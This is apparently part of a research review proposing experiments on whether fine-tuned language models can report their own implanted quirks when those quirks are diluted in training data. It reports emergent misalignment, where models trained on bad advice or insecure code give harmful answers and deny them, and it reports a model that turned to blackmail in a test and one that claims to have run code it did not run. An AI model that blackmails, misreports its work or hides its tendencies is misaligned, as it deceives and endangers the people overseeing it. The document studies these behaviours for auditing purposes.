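Halving the number of bad examples at a constant share lowered the misalignment rate by only a quarter. Most of the methods that also lowered the share reduced misalignment much further. The exception was the gradient method, which left fewer bad examples than the activation comparison but twice as much misalignment. Variation between training runs may explain some of that gap, but the rest would have to come from which examples remained. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples lowered misalignment by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones were removed. An experimenter who dilutes a quirk by discarding examples should therefore choose them at random and repeat the choice several times.

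The topic of the training examples can also determine whether a model reports its behaviour at all. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six undiluted datasets. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They also sampled ten answers to each of 350 provocative questions and counted how often at least one of the ten was harmful.

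| Training data | Harmful answers, worst of ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical, extreme sports and risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models in the last three rows also failed to recognise their harmful answers. Given one of its own harmful answers and an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own as the more likely answer only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

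The split is less sharp than the forced choice makes it look. On a self-assessment scale from 0 to 1, the models in the last three rows scored 0.28 to 0.41, well above the original model's 0.04 and close to the average for the insecure-code models of Vaugrante and colleagues. Training changed how these models described themselves, but not enough to change their choice between two extremes. A forced choice could therefore make self-report seem to disappear under dilution when it had only weakened.

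Two models can be equally harmful yet describe themselves in opposite ways, even without dilution. This is a problem for any experiment that makes a dataset more varied by adding subjects, since the new subjects may change self-report independently of the added variety. Matching the models on how much they express the tendency overall would not remove the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that models with the same misalignment rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways. Dubiński and colleagues found that as they added more insecure code, misalignment rose on average across all questions but fell on one about what the model would wish for.

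### One quirk written as two datasets

Suppose the quirk is a preference for options that can be undone later. An experimenter could write 4,000 examples of it in either of these ways.

| | Uniform dataset | Varied dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | "Jacket A costs $90 with free returns. Jacket B costs $70, final sale. A or B?", repeated with other products and prices | A choice between two flats, a request to tidy a folder, an essay on a town square, a question about a first tattoo |
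| Responses | "A" | Recommends the monthly lease, archives files instead of deleting them, argues for movable planters, suggests a temporary tattoo |
| What the examples share | Shopping, prices, return policies, one-letter answers and the preference | The preference |

After training on the uniform set, a model may mention refunds when asked about its habits simply because it has become likely to mention them in any context. A lenient judge could count this as a report of the quirk. If the reports came only from this tendency, training on more varied examples should reduce them.

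The argument for the opposite result is that the varied examples share only the general preference, which English has ordinary words for, such as "cautious about commitment". Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in a similar way. In their account, the original model has already learned many characters from its training text, and strengthening one of them makes all the bad answers more likely at once. Characters usually come with descriptions, so a quirk learned as a character trait should be easier for the model to report than one learned as a rule about jackets.

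Variety might also produce neither result. With ten examples each from 400 situations, a model might learn a few hundred separate habits about leases, files and tattoos without combining them. It would show the quirk in those situations but have no general policy to report. An experimenter could detect this by testing the model in situations absent from the training data. If the quirk does not appear there, the model never learned it as a general policy.

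To score the two models fairly, the judge needs a description of what each model does in tests, which may differ from what the experimenter meant to teach. For example, "I favour shops that accept returns" is an accurate report from the first model, but a judge who expects a preference for reversible choices would mark it wrong.

Existing results do not show which effect is stronger. The risk data that Betley and colleagues used was varied in content but uniform in format, and format can have large effects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment after rewriting advice as coding tasks, or coding tasks as advice, with the content unchanged. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but the result changed when the researchers removed a superficial difference between the datasets without changing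 the meaning. Experiments should therefore vary format and content separately.

### Blocks of data in ordinary post-training

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that some tendencies come from small, uniform blocks of data, whereas dilution experiments usually assume that ordinary training scatters a tendency across many sources. They studied the research institute Ai2's open model Tülu 3, whose roughly 940,000 post-training examples are public. They built one tool to search for odd behaviour and another to find which features of the training prompts accompany it.

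In about 250 of those examples, a question assumes something false about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects it. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form, and it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test the cause, the researchers trained models with different numbers of these corrections. The unwanted denials became rarer when they removed corrections or added questions about true inventions with proper answers. The denials also became rarer when they removed the rest of the dataset that the corrections came from, about 11,000 examples of pushing back against users, so this less specific data had contributed too.

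This block makes up about 0.03% of the data, a share hundreds of times smaller than the 6% to 15% for the rare quirks that Shenoy and colleagues trained. The numbers of examples are much closer, at 250 compared with 600 to 1,500. A quirk planted in a few hundred examples could therefore be a realistic stand-in for this kind of tendency, provided that the experimenter keeps the examples uniform, rather than spreading them over many subjects, and adds a great deal of filler.

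These tendencies depend on cues that work much like triggers. Tülu 3 is more likely to write unrequested code when a prompt uses words like "elucidate", because 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of that word in its data come from a single coding dataset. A general question about the model's habits contains no such cue. An unrelated conversation before the question can also change the model's behavior. When Murray and colleagues put other exchanges before the invention questions, the model wrongly denied true claims less often, even when those exchanges were corrections. Expression and self-report are therefore hard to compare unless both tests use the same surrounding text.

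Another block, of 220 prompts, trains self-description directly by teaching Tülu 3 who made it. A model can evidently learn a fact about itself despite extreme dilution if the data states it explicitly. But this is closer to recalling a document than to noticing a habit. Tülu 3 also does not apply the lesson only to itself, and sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too, much as the risk-seeking models described "my friend Lucy" as risk-seeking.

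### Tendencies that remain after filtering

Other tendencies don't seem to come from a particular block of training examples. Rosser and Lee took a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 from before its post-training and trained it on 25,000 examples sampled from the public post-training data. They studied seven tendencies, including heavy use of bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each tendency, they ranked the training examples by how much they were estimated to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

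Removing the examples that seemed most responsible for a tendency seldom worked better than removing the same number at random, though refusing harmful requests was a clear exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents mention feelings or concerns together with the word "valid", but after the researchers removed the 10% that seemed most responsible, the model used the phrase as often as before. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not make bold text less common. Training only on coding problems brought back most of the tendencies, though bold text and the validation of feelings were weaker and refusals did not return.

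Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already given the model one or more assistant characters with these habits, and that almost any post-training data brings such a character out. Their measurements leave room for doubt because the scores for each tendency partly reflect whether the model was acting as an assistant at all. Before post-training, the model gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time. Their short training raised this to 49%, compared with 98% for the published model.

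If their explanation is right, a planted quirk is a poor stand-in for a habit that belongs to the assistant character. Removing all the risky financial advice from their test mixture brought misalignment to zero because everything else in the mixture was neutral or worked against it. Nearly every example of good assistant behaviour supports a habit of the assistant character, even if the example does not show that habit, so the quirk share has no clear meaning there. In the simple model, such a habit is hardly diluted at all, and lowering a planted quirk's share from 50% to 5% would not make the quirk more like such a habit.

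The interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes a case between a block and a general character. They trained Gemini 3 Flash, before its usual post-training, on 10,000 OLMo prompts. When the training answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. It largely did neither when trained on OLMo's original answers. The team then mixed the two sets of answers at random. Doubts about the date increased smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, while blackmail reached high levels at a lower share. These results give a dilution curve for tendencies that nobody planted, although the team measured only behaviour.

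They also changed the answers to particular prompts. For 734 of the prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using OLMo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the doubts about the date, but deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail when they replaced the answers to 540 role-play prompts or deleted those prompts. After a deletion, the model still learns the behavior from related data, whereas replacing the answers teaches it to do something else.

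In a dilution experiment, ordinary answers to prompts that would trigger the quirk teach the model another way to respond, while filler on other subjects only makes the quirk examples a smaller share of the training mixture. Filler can also contain a milder form of the quirk if the same model wrote both the filler and the quirk examples, as probably happened in AuditBench.

### Self-report about tendencies that nobody planted

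Blandfort and Pawar found a near-zero correlation between models' predictions and their behaviour for the kind of tendency that dilution experiments are meant to imitate. Some of the predictions were uninformative. When asked how often it would abandon a correct exam answer, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

Such failures would mean little if the models had nothing distinctive to report. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each of their nine evaluations was specific to the individual model. The share was about 4% for a capability test, since most models do worse on the same subjects, and up to 97% for tests of whether an AI agent breaks a company's policies. Direct self-report was equally poor on both kinds of test, with correlations of +0.06 on capability and +0.01 and +0.08 on the two policy tests.

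Other models' answers about themselves, and their measured behaviour, both predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Even when a model had seen the exact test items, its predictions scored +0.24, while the average of other models' predictions about themselves scored +0.35 and the average of their measured behaviour scored +0.53. This fits the idea that many tendencies belong to a shared assistant character. A model that describes the typical assistant will be right about those tendencies but wrong wherever it differs from the others.

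The study cannot show that dilution causes the failure, because it has no undiluted version of the same models. It also has no information on where each tendency came from. Work on Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 suggests that some tendencies come from small blocks of training data and others from almost all of it.

Two of the study's findings point to causes that would also affect an undiluted quirk. One is a bias towards flattering answers. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than their estimate for capable AI agents in general. A model with this bias would understate a harmful quirk no matter how concentrated its training was, but using a harmless quirk avoids most of this problem.

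The other possible cause is the kind of question. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can't read off how often it does something across many situations, because the computation that produces a single answer doesn't represent that rate anywhere. They tried to teach four models their own rates by fine-tuning them on records of their behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their new descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before it.

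## Experiments that would answer the question

Researchers can already vary a quirk's share of the training mixture and measure both the model's behaviour and its self-report. Three designs would each answer part of the question. From least to most expensive, they are a new analysis of existing models, a grid of models trained for the purpose, and a quirk added during an open model's post-training. All three are proposals, except for the parts credited to a source.

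### Reanalysing the rare-quirk models

Shenoy and colleagues released their models and training data, including the 100 models in which 6% to 15% of the examples show the quirk. An experimenter could measure both outcomes in each of these models and fit a regression:

logit(*r*ᵢ) = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(*q*ᵢ) + β₂ logit(*e*ᵢ) + β₃ logit(*f*ᵢ)

For model *i*, *r* is the report rate, *q* the quirk share, *e* the expression rate and *f* the rate at which models without the quirk claim to have it. The logit function converts a rate to log-odds. A positive β₁ would mean that, among models that express their quirks equally often, those with a lower quirk share report them less often.

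The share of quirk examples in the released models' training data varies too little for a clear answer. In an invented example, each tenfold cut in the share lowers the log-odds of a report by 2, so models that report their quirk 20% of the time at a share of 15% would do so about 10% of the time at 6%. But some quirks are easier to describe than others. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, an estimate of the effect of a tenfold cut from 100 models would have a margin of about ±2.6, more than the effect itself. Spreading the same 100 models over six shares from 1% to 100% would narrow the margin to about ±0.4. The released models also can't be used to distinguish the effect of the share from that of the number of quirk examples, because every dataset has 10,000 examples and a share of 6% always means 600 of them.

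Controlling for expression is difficult too. If every model learned its data perfectly, its expression rate would equal its quirk share, and no regression could separate their effects. The analysis relies on some models learning their data better than others. Noise in the measured expression rates is also a problem because controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the influence of expression, and the remainder can look like an effect of share. Blandfort and Pawar handled similar noise by simulating how well a perfect predictor could score given the number of samples behind each rate. They dropped cases in which the rates were too noisy to rank. Here, 1,000 answers per model would be enough to estimate an expression rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points.

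Models that never show their quirk need a separate test, because they may have learned nothing. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe one that could help in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but update only a small random fraction of its trainable parameters, typically 3% to 25%. Under this restriction, a model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns it more readily than a model that doesn't. Training 5% of the parameters separated all five models with hidden behaviours from their controls, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do.

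The test also detected a habit that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. Training 5% of the parameters brought out this behaviour 64% as strongly as training all of them, compared with 0% for two behaviours the model is not known to have. An experimenter could run the test on a rare-quirk model that never shows its quirk and on a model trained only on ordinary answers. If the first model learned the quirk more readily, that would show it had retained something from training, although it might still be unable to describe it.

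Spontaneous reports may be too scarce to analyse, because even the less diluted Qwen models gave them less than 10% of the time. Elicited reports would provide more data but require a new adapter trained only on the other categories. Shenoy and colleagues found ways to reduce the training data needed. Training on 40% of the quirky models preserved most of an adapter's performance, and using 12 training samples per model instead of about 100 lowered the report rate by only 6%.

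For each rare quirk, the experimenter could also train a model on only the 600 to 1,500 quirky answers. Each diluted model would then have an undiluted counterpart trained on the same quirk examples, so the comparison would no longer depend on the narrow range of shares of quirky answers.

### A grid of mixtures

Researchers could train new models to cover the full range of shares that quirk examples can make up in the training mixture. In the grid below, one column keeps the total at 4,000 examples and the other keeps the number of quirk examples at 400.

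| Quirk share | Fixed total: quirk + filler | Fixed quirk count: quirk + filler |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000 + 0 | 400 + 0 |
| 50% | 2,000 + 2,000 | 400 + 400 |
| 25% | 1,000 + 3,000 | 400 + 1,200 |
| 10% | 400 + 3,600 | 400 + 3,600 |
| 3% | 120 + 3,880 | 400 + about 12,900 |
| 1% | 40 + 3,960 | 400 + 39,600 |

The columns share the 10% mixture, so there are 11 different mixtures. Each has a uniform and a varied version, which makes 22 cells. One pass through all of them takes about 160,000 examples per quirk, and half of those are in the two cells where 400 quirk examples make up 1% of the mixture.

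The quirk should depend on a subject that the filler never mentions, so that a model can still show it on every relevant prompt when quirk examples make up only 1% of the training mixture. If a quirk appears at random, like the rare quirks, its expression rate would fall with the share of quirk examples, and the experimenter could not match the rate across mixtures. Szablewski and colleagues used three quirks tied to a subject: a preference for Italian food, a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions, and a set of false beliefs about baking cakes. For the food quirk, the uniform version of the training data might contain only requests for a dinner suggestion, while the varied version might spread the preference over menus, short stories, travel plans and nutrition advice.

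The filler can itself change self-report. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to show demographic biases when answering medical questions, with and without an equal amount of chat data. One chat dataset made the models use bullet lists in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Another halved first-person narration. A model that has learned to talk about itself less may also report its quirk less, and an experimenter could mistake this for an effect of dilution.

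Having the original model write the filler answers should avoid most of this problem, because the model then has little new style to learn. The experimenter should also train models on the filler alone and check the filler for duplicates. Szablewski and colleagues found after their experiments that one of their filler datasets contained many duplicates.

### How matching expression can bias the result

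To separate dilution from weak learning, the experimenter has to tune training in each condition until the models show the quirk equally often, preferably about 60% of the time, because differences in quirk strength are hard to detect near 100%. But a model trained on 1% quirk data may need a higher learning rate or more passes through its examples, and it receives far more updates in total. If it then reports its quirk less often, the cause could be the filler data or the extra training.

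Scaling the LoRA adapter is a way to change expression without further training. Wang, Bau and Wallace combine the weights of the original model, *W*₀, with those of the fine-tuned model, *W*₁:

*W*(*g*) = (1 − *g*)*W*₀ + *gW*₁

For a LoRA adapter, this is the same as multiplying the added weights by *g*. In one model that recommended aggressive treatment for younger patients, the bias stayed about as strong at *g* = 0.8 as at full strength. At 0.6 and lower, it fell below the level the researchers required.

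An experimenter could scale an undiluted model through many values of *g* and plot its report rate against its expression rate. The curve would show the report rate to expect from a weaker quirk with the same training data. A diluted model that falls well below the curve reports its quirk less often than its expression rate predicts. Since a scaled-down model may differ from one that stopped learning early, the experimenter should draw a second curve from checkpoints saved during training. If the two curves differ by as much as the supposed effect of dilution, comparing models with equal expression rates can't settle the question.

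Another check would give two models the same number of updates. The experimenter could train one model on 39,600 filler examples and then on 400 quirk examples, and train the other on the same 40,000 examples in mixed order. If only the mixed model reports its quirk less than expected from how strongly it shows the quirk, the extra training alone can't explain the difference.

In some cells, the experimenter should also reach the target expression rate in two ways, for example with more passes in one run and a higher learning rate in another. If the two runs differ in how often the model describes its quirk, small differences between cells would be meaningless. Some cells may never reach the target. A model that sees 40 quirk examples among 4,000 might need dozens of passes, and it would be better to report that the behaviour itself faded than to force a match.

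Choosing checkpoints on noisy measurements also introduces error. If an experimenter tries ten checkpoints and keeps the one that scores closest to 60%, some of that closeness is luck. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning their models on one set of prompts and measuring the final rates on another. The second set should be large, because the margin of error for an expression rate of 60% is about 7 percentage points with 200 prompts and about 3 with 1,000.

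On average, the trained models leaked their quirks into 0.14% of answers in unrelated conversations, and the worst model did so in 1.0%. Leakage matters more in a dilution experiment, because a judge could mistake a leaked quirk for self-report.

### A quirk inside an open post-training pipeline

The most realistic design mixes the quirk into the data of a real post-training run. Szablewski and colleagues did this when they repeated OLMo 2's preference training, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They considered four ways of inserting a quirk: changing which answer in a pair counts as better, rewriting answers, adding examples from other datasets, and generating new pairs. Changing which answer counts as better seems closest to how a quirk would arise by accident, since it requires no new text and could result from a slight bias among the people or models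 that rate answers.

The experimenter should use the same method whatever the quirk data's share of the training mixture. When the researchers replaced their submarine data with newly generated examples and again matched how much the models expressed the quirk, the models became harder to read with two of three outside tools.

Their models had about 1 billion parameters and might have been unable to describe any quirk. OLMo 3 has a 32-billion-parameter version, but size alone may not be enough, since the larger Qwen models spontaneously reported their quirks no more often than the small ones. The experimenter should first fine-tune the candidate model on an undiluted quirk, and move on to diluting it only if the model reports the quirk in, say, at least 40% of answers after subtracting false confessions.

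Testing each quirk at each share of the training data would normally take a separate run, which would be very expensive with a model of this size. One run could instead contain ten unrelated quirks, two at each of five shares from 3% down to 0.03%, which together would take up less than 9% of the data. A second run with ten other quirks would let each run serve as the other's baseline. Further runs could give the same quirks different shares, so that the easiest quirks to describe aren't always the most concentrated.

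With ten quirks in one model, an open question is a poor test of any single quirk, because the model might mention another. When Shenoy and colleagues asked 100 general questions of a model trained to exploit 52 flaws in reward models, it reported only 2 of the 52 behaviours without an introspection adapter and 16 with one. The experimenter would therefore also need to ask about each quirk separately.

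Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, might be a substitute for dilution that takes fewer resources. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on answers written by models with implanted quirks. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the new models and 41.1% of the time in the directly trained ones, although both kinds showed it about equally often. They suggest that a quirk is harder to detect when the training answers keep the teacher's ordinary style. It is unknown whether this also makes the quirk harder for the model itself to report.

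### Questions and false confessions

The experimenter needs to ask both open and multiple-choice questions, since a model trained on the diluted mixture might recognise its quirk in a list without being able to describe it. Some of the open questions should mention the quirk's subject and others should not, because the model may be able to describe the quirk only when the question mentions its subject.

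The question format can make a large difference. The correlation between models' answers and their measured behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when Blandfort and Pawar asked which of two situations would bring out more of a behaviour, instead of asking for its rate. This was partly because models that had denied everything now had to choose. Blandfort and Pawar think even this signal is mostly about AI assistants in general.

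Every model should answer questions about its own quirk and every other model's. The answers form a square table, with correct reports on the diagonal and false claims everywhere else. If a model claims other models' quirks as often as its own, its answers show no self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar made a similar comparison and found that a model's predictions, even with the test items in view, correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The table also provides a baseline for each quirk, which is how often models without the quirk claim to have it.

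The wrong answers in multiple-choice questions can be the other models' quirks, with one option for having no unusual habit. The experimenter should vary the order of the options and subtract from the model's accuracy the rate at which models trained only on filler pick the correct answer. Asking the same questions about AI assistants in general would show whether training had changed the model's answers about itself specifically or about assistants as a group.

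Most experiments use a language model to score open answers, so experimenters should check how strictly it scores. Under the scoring instructions used by Shenoy and colleagues, "I have issues with response length" counts as an acceptable description of a model that writes too much. If an undiluted model described its exact habit and a diluted one gave only a vague answer like this, both would pass, so precision should be scored separately. Human raters should also check a sample of the scores. When Kutsyk and Zieliński had raters review reports that their judge had classed as describing a broad behaviour, the raters agreed with only about 30% of those labels.

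The experiment should also classify failed reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński separate invented behaviours, near misses, claims that any assistant might make, answers that perform the behaviour instead of describing it, and incoherent text. If dilution mainly turns correct reports into ordinary assistant claims, the quirk may no longer be active when the model answers questions about itself. More incoherent text would suggest damage to the model. Vaugrante and colleagues found that their models trained on insecure code often gave random or unsuitable outputs, such as instructions about code. Counting these as denials would make self-report look weaker than it is.

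### Whether the model is reading its own output

A model that has just shown its quirk can describe it from the conversation, even if it couldn't have done so beforehand. For example, it might recommend lasagne and then say that it tends to recommend Italian food. To prevent this, each self-report question should start a new conversation that contains no examples of the behaviour. The experimenter can also ask some questions after the model has shown its quirk, and compare the answers to measure how much the examples help. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares a shared message thread with separate conversations as one of three factors in its design.

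Even in a new conversation, the model can read the answer it is writing. A model with the imaginary-weather quirk might open with a remark about drizzle and then say that it likes to talk about the weather. To test for this, the experimenter could cut each answer just before the description and have the original model continue it. If the original model often names the quirk too, the text already written was enough to reveal it. Multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter avoid the problem, provided the model doesn't reason in writing first.

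### Lost knowledge or lost disclosure

If a diluted model stops reporting its quirk, it may lack the information or merely fail to mention it. An introspection adapter can help distinguish these cases if it gets the model to report the quirk, which would suggest that the model still has the information. A failure would be uninformative, because different fine-tuning settings alone can make an adapter fail.

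The experimenter should keep the fine-tuning settings as similar as possible across shares and use several elicitation methods. One could be the adapter that Kutsyk and Zieliński train separately for each model. It comes with a useful control, since they got no reports when they trained it towards a random direction instead of the one that represents the learned behaviour. Running every method on the filler-only models would show how often it produces the right description by chance.

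An adapter may also change the behaviour the model is supposed to report. The experimenter should measure the quirk's expression again with the adapter attached, since a correct description is less impressive if the model no longer shows the quirk.

### General damage

Models that show a quirk equally often can differ greatly in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace compared two cake-baking models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. Both showed the quirk 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself and broke down. If the damaged model were also the diluted one, its poor self-report would not be evidence about the effect of dilution.

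They propose several tests that compare a quirky model with its original:

- a count of how often the quirk appears when its trigger is absent
- accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge
- scores on MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade conversation
- whether a judge can tell the two models' reasoning on school mathematics problems apart
- whether the difference in activations on ordinary web text reveals the quirk

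The tests detect damage that expression rates don't measure. In 80 small models trained to follow a hidden decision rule, conversation scores were 85.7% of the original model's, and the score for natural-looking reasoning was 46.7%. Retraining the models on pairs of better and worse answers recovered much of the loss.

The first four tests suit a dilution experiment. The activation test measures something that dilution is likely to change, so an experimenter should report its result as an outcome rather than use it to exclude models.

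Damage to a model's capabilities may either reduce or increase what it reveals about a quirk. Among models with a racial bias, those that kept more medical knowledge mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning (rank correlation 0.34). Among models with a gender bias, a tool that reads activations detected less of the bias in those that kept better conversation skills (correlation −0.40). Experimenters therefore can't correct for damage with a fixed adjustment and should compare diluted and undiluted models with similar capability scores.

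Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data to model organisms without another reason. A dilution experiment has one, but their results make the filler-only models and the choice of filler more important.

### How many models the experiment needs

Suppose that undiluted models report their quirk 40% of the time and diluted models with the same expression rate report it 25% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent answers needed in each group is

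*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)²

= 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225 ≈ 149

About 150 answers sounds easy, but answers from the same model are not independent. A model that reports its quirk once will probably do so again. With *m* questions per model and a correlation of ρ between answers from the same model, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 50 questions and a correlation of 0.3,

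1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7

149 × 15.7 ≈ 2,340 answers

2,340 / 50 ≈ 47 models per group

An experimenter who treated the answers as independent would train 3 models per group when 47 are needed. Asking more questions hardly helps, since each group would still need 45 models with unlimited questions, compared with 56 with 10 questions per model. The correlation between answers from the same model matters much more. Each group would need 18 models if it were 0.1 and 76 if it were 0.5. The value of 0.3 used here is an assumption, and a small pilot study should replace it with an estimate.

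Training the same quirks in both groups further reduces the number of models needed. If models tend to report the same quirks often whether or not the quirks are diluted, comparing the two versions of each quirk removes much of the variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the versions' report rates, the experiment would need 24 quirks, or 48 models instead of 94. A conclusion about quirks in general requires several different quirks rather than several training runs of one.

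Filling all 22 cells with 47 models each would take 1,034 models, about one and a half times as many as Shenoy and colleagues trained. A better start would be two cells with the same 400 quirk examples, one without filler and one with 3,600 filler examples. The other cells can have fewer models, because a trend fitted across all six shares uses the data more efficiently than separate comparisons.

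Showing that there is no difference requires more data. To conclude that the report rates differ by less than 15 percentage points, with 80% power when both true rates are 40%, an experimenter needs about 183 independent answers, or 58 models, per group. When Blandfort and Pawar compared self-report in large and small models, the difference was only 0.02, but the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so they declined to call the two groups equal. They had also written down their main claims before looking at the final test data, and three results did not hold up as specified. A dilution experiment allows many choices of quirk, question and matching rule, so researchers should also fix its main comparison in advance.

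### What each outcome would imply

The outcomes below refer to two comparisons, one between models whose training differs only in dilution and one between models matched on how much they express the quirk.

| Outcome | What the experimenter would see | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Both fade | With the same training, diluted models show and report the quirk less. At matched expression, their report rates equal those of undiluted models. | Dilution weakens learning and has no separate effect on self-report. Asking should work for strong tendencies, and auditors need other methods mainly for weak ones. |
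| Only reports fade | At matched expression, diluted models report the quirk less, both spontaneously and with every method of elicitation. | A strong tendency could go unreported. The model may lack the information or the methods may be too weak, so auditors should rely on behavioural tests and outside tools. |
| Only spontaneous reports fade | At matched expression, diluted models report the quirk less when simply asked, but elicited reports are as common as in undiluted models. | The model still has the information but does not disclose it. Better elicitation could make self-report useful for tendencies from ordinary training. |
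| Neither fades | Expression and reports stay about the same down to the lowest share tested. | Narrow training does not explain why models can describe implanted quirks. Their poor self-report about ordinary tendencies must have another cause, such as harder questions or a bias towards flattering answers. |
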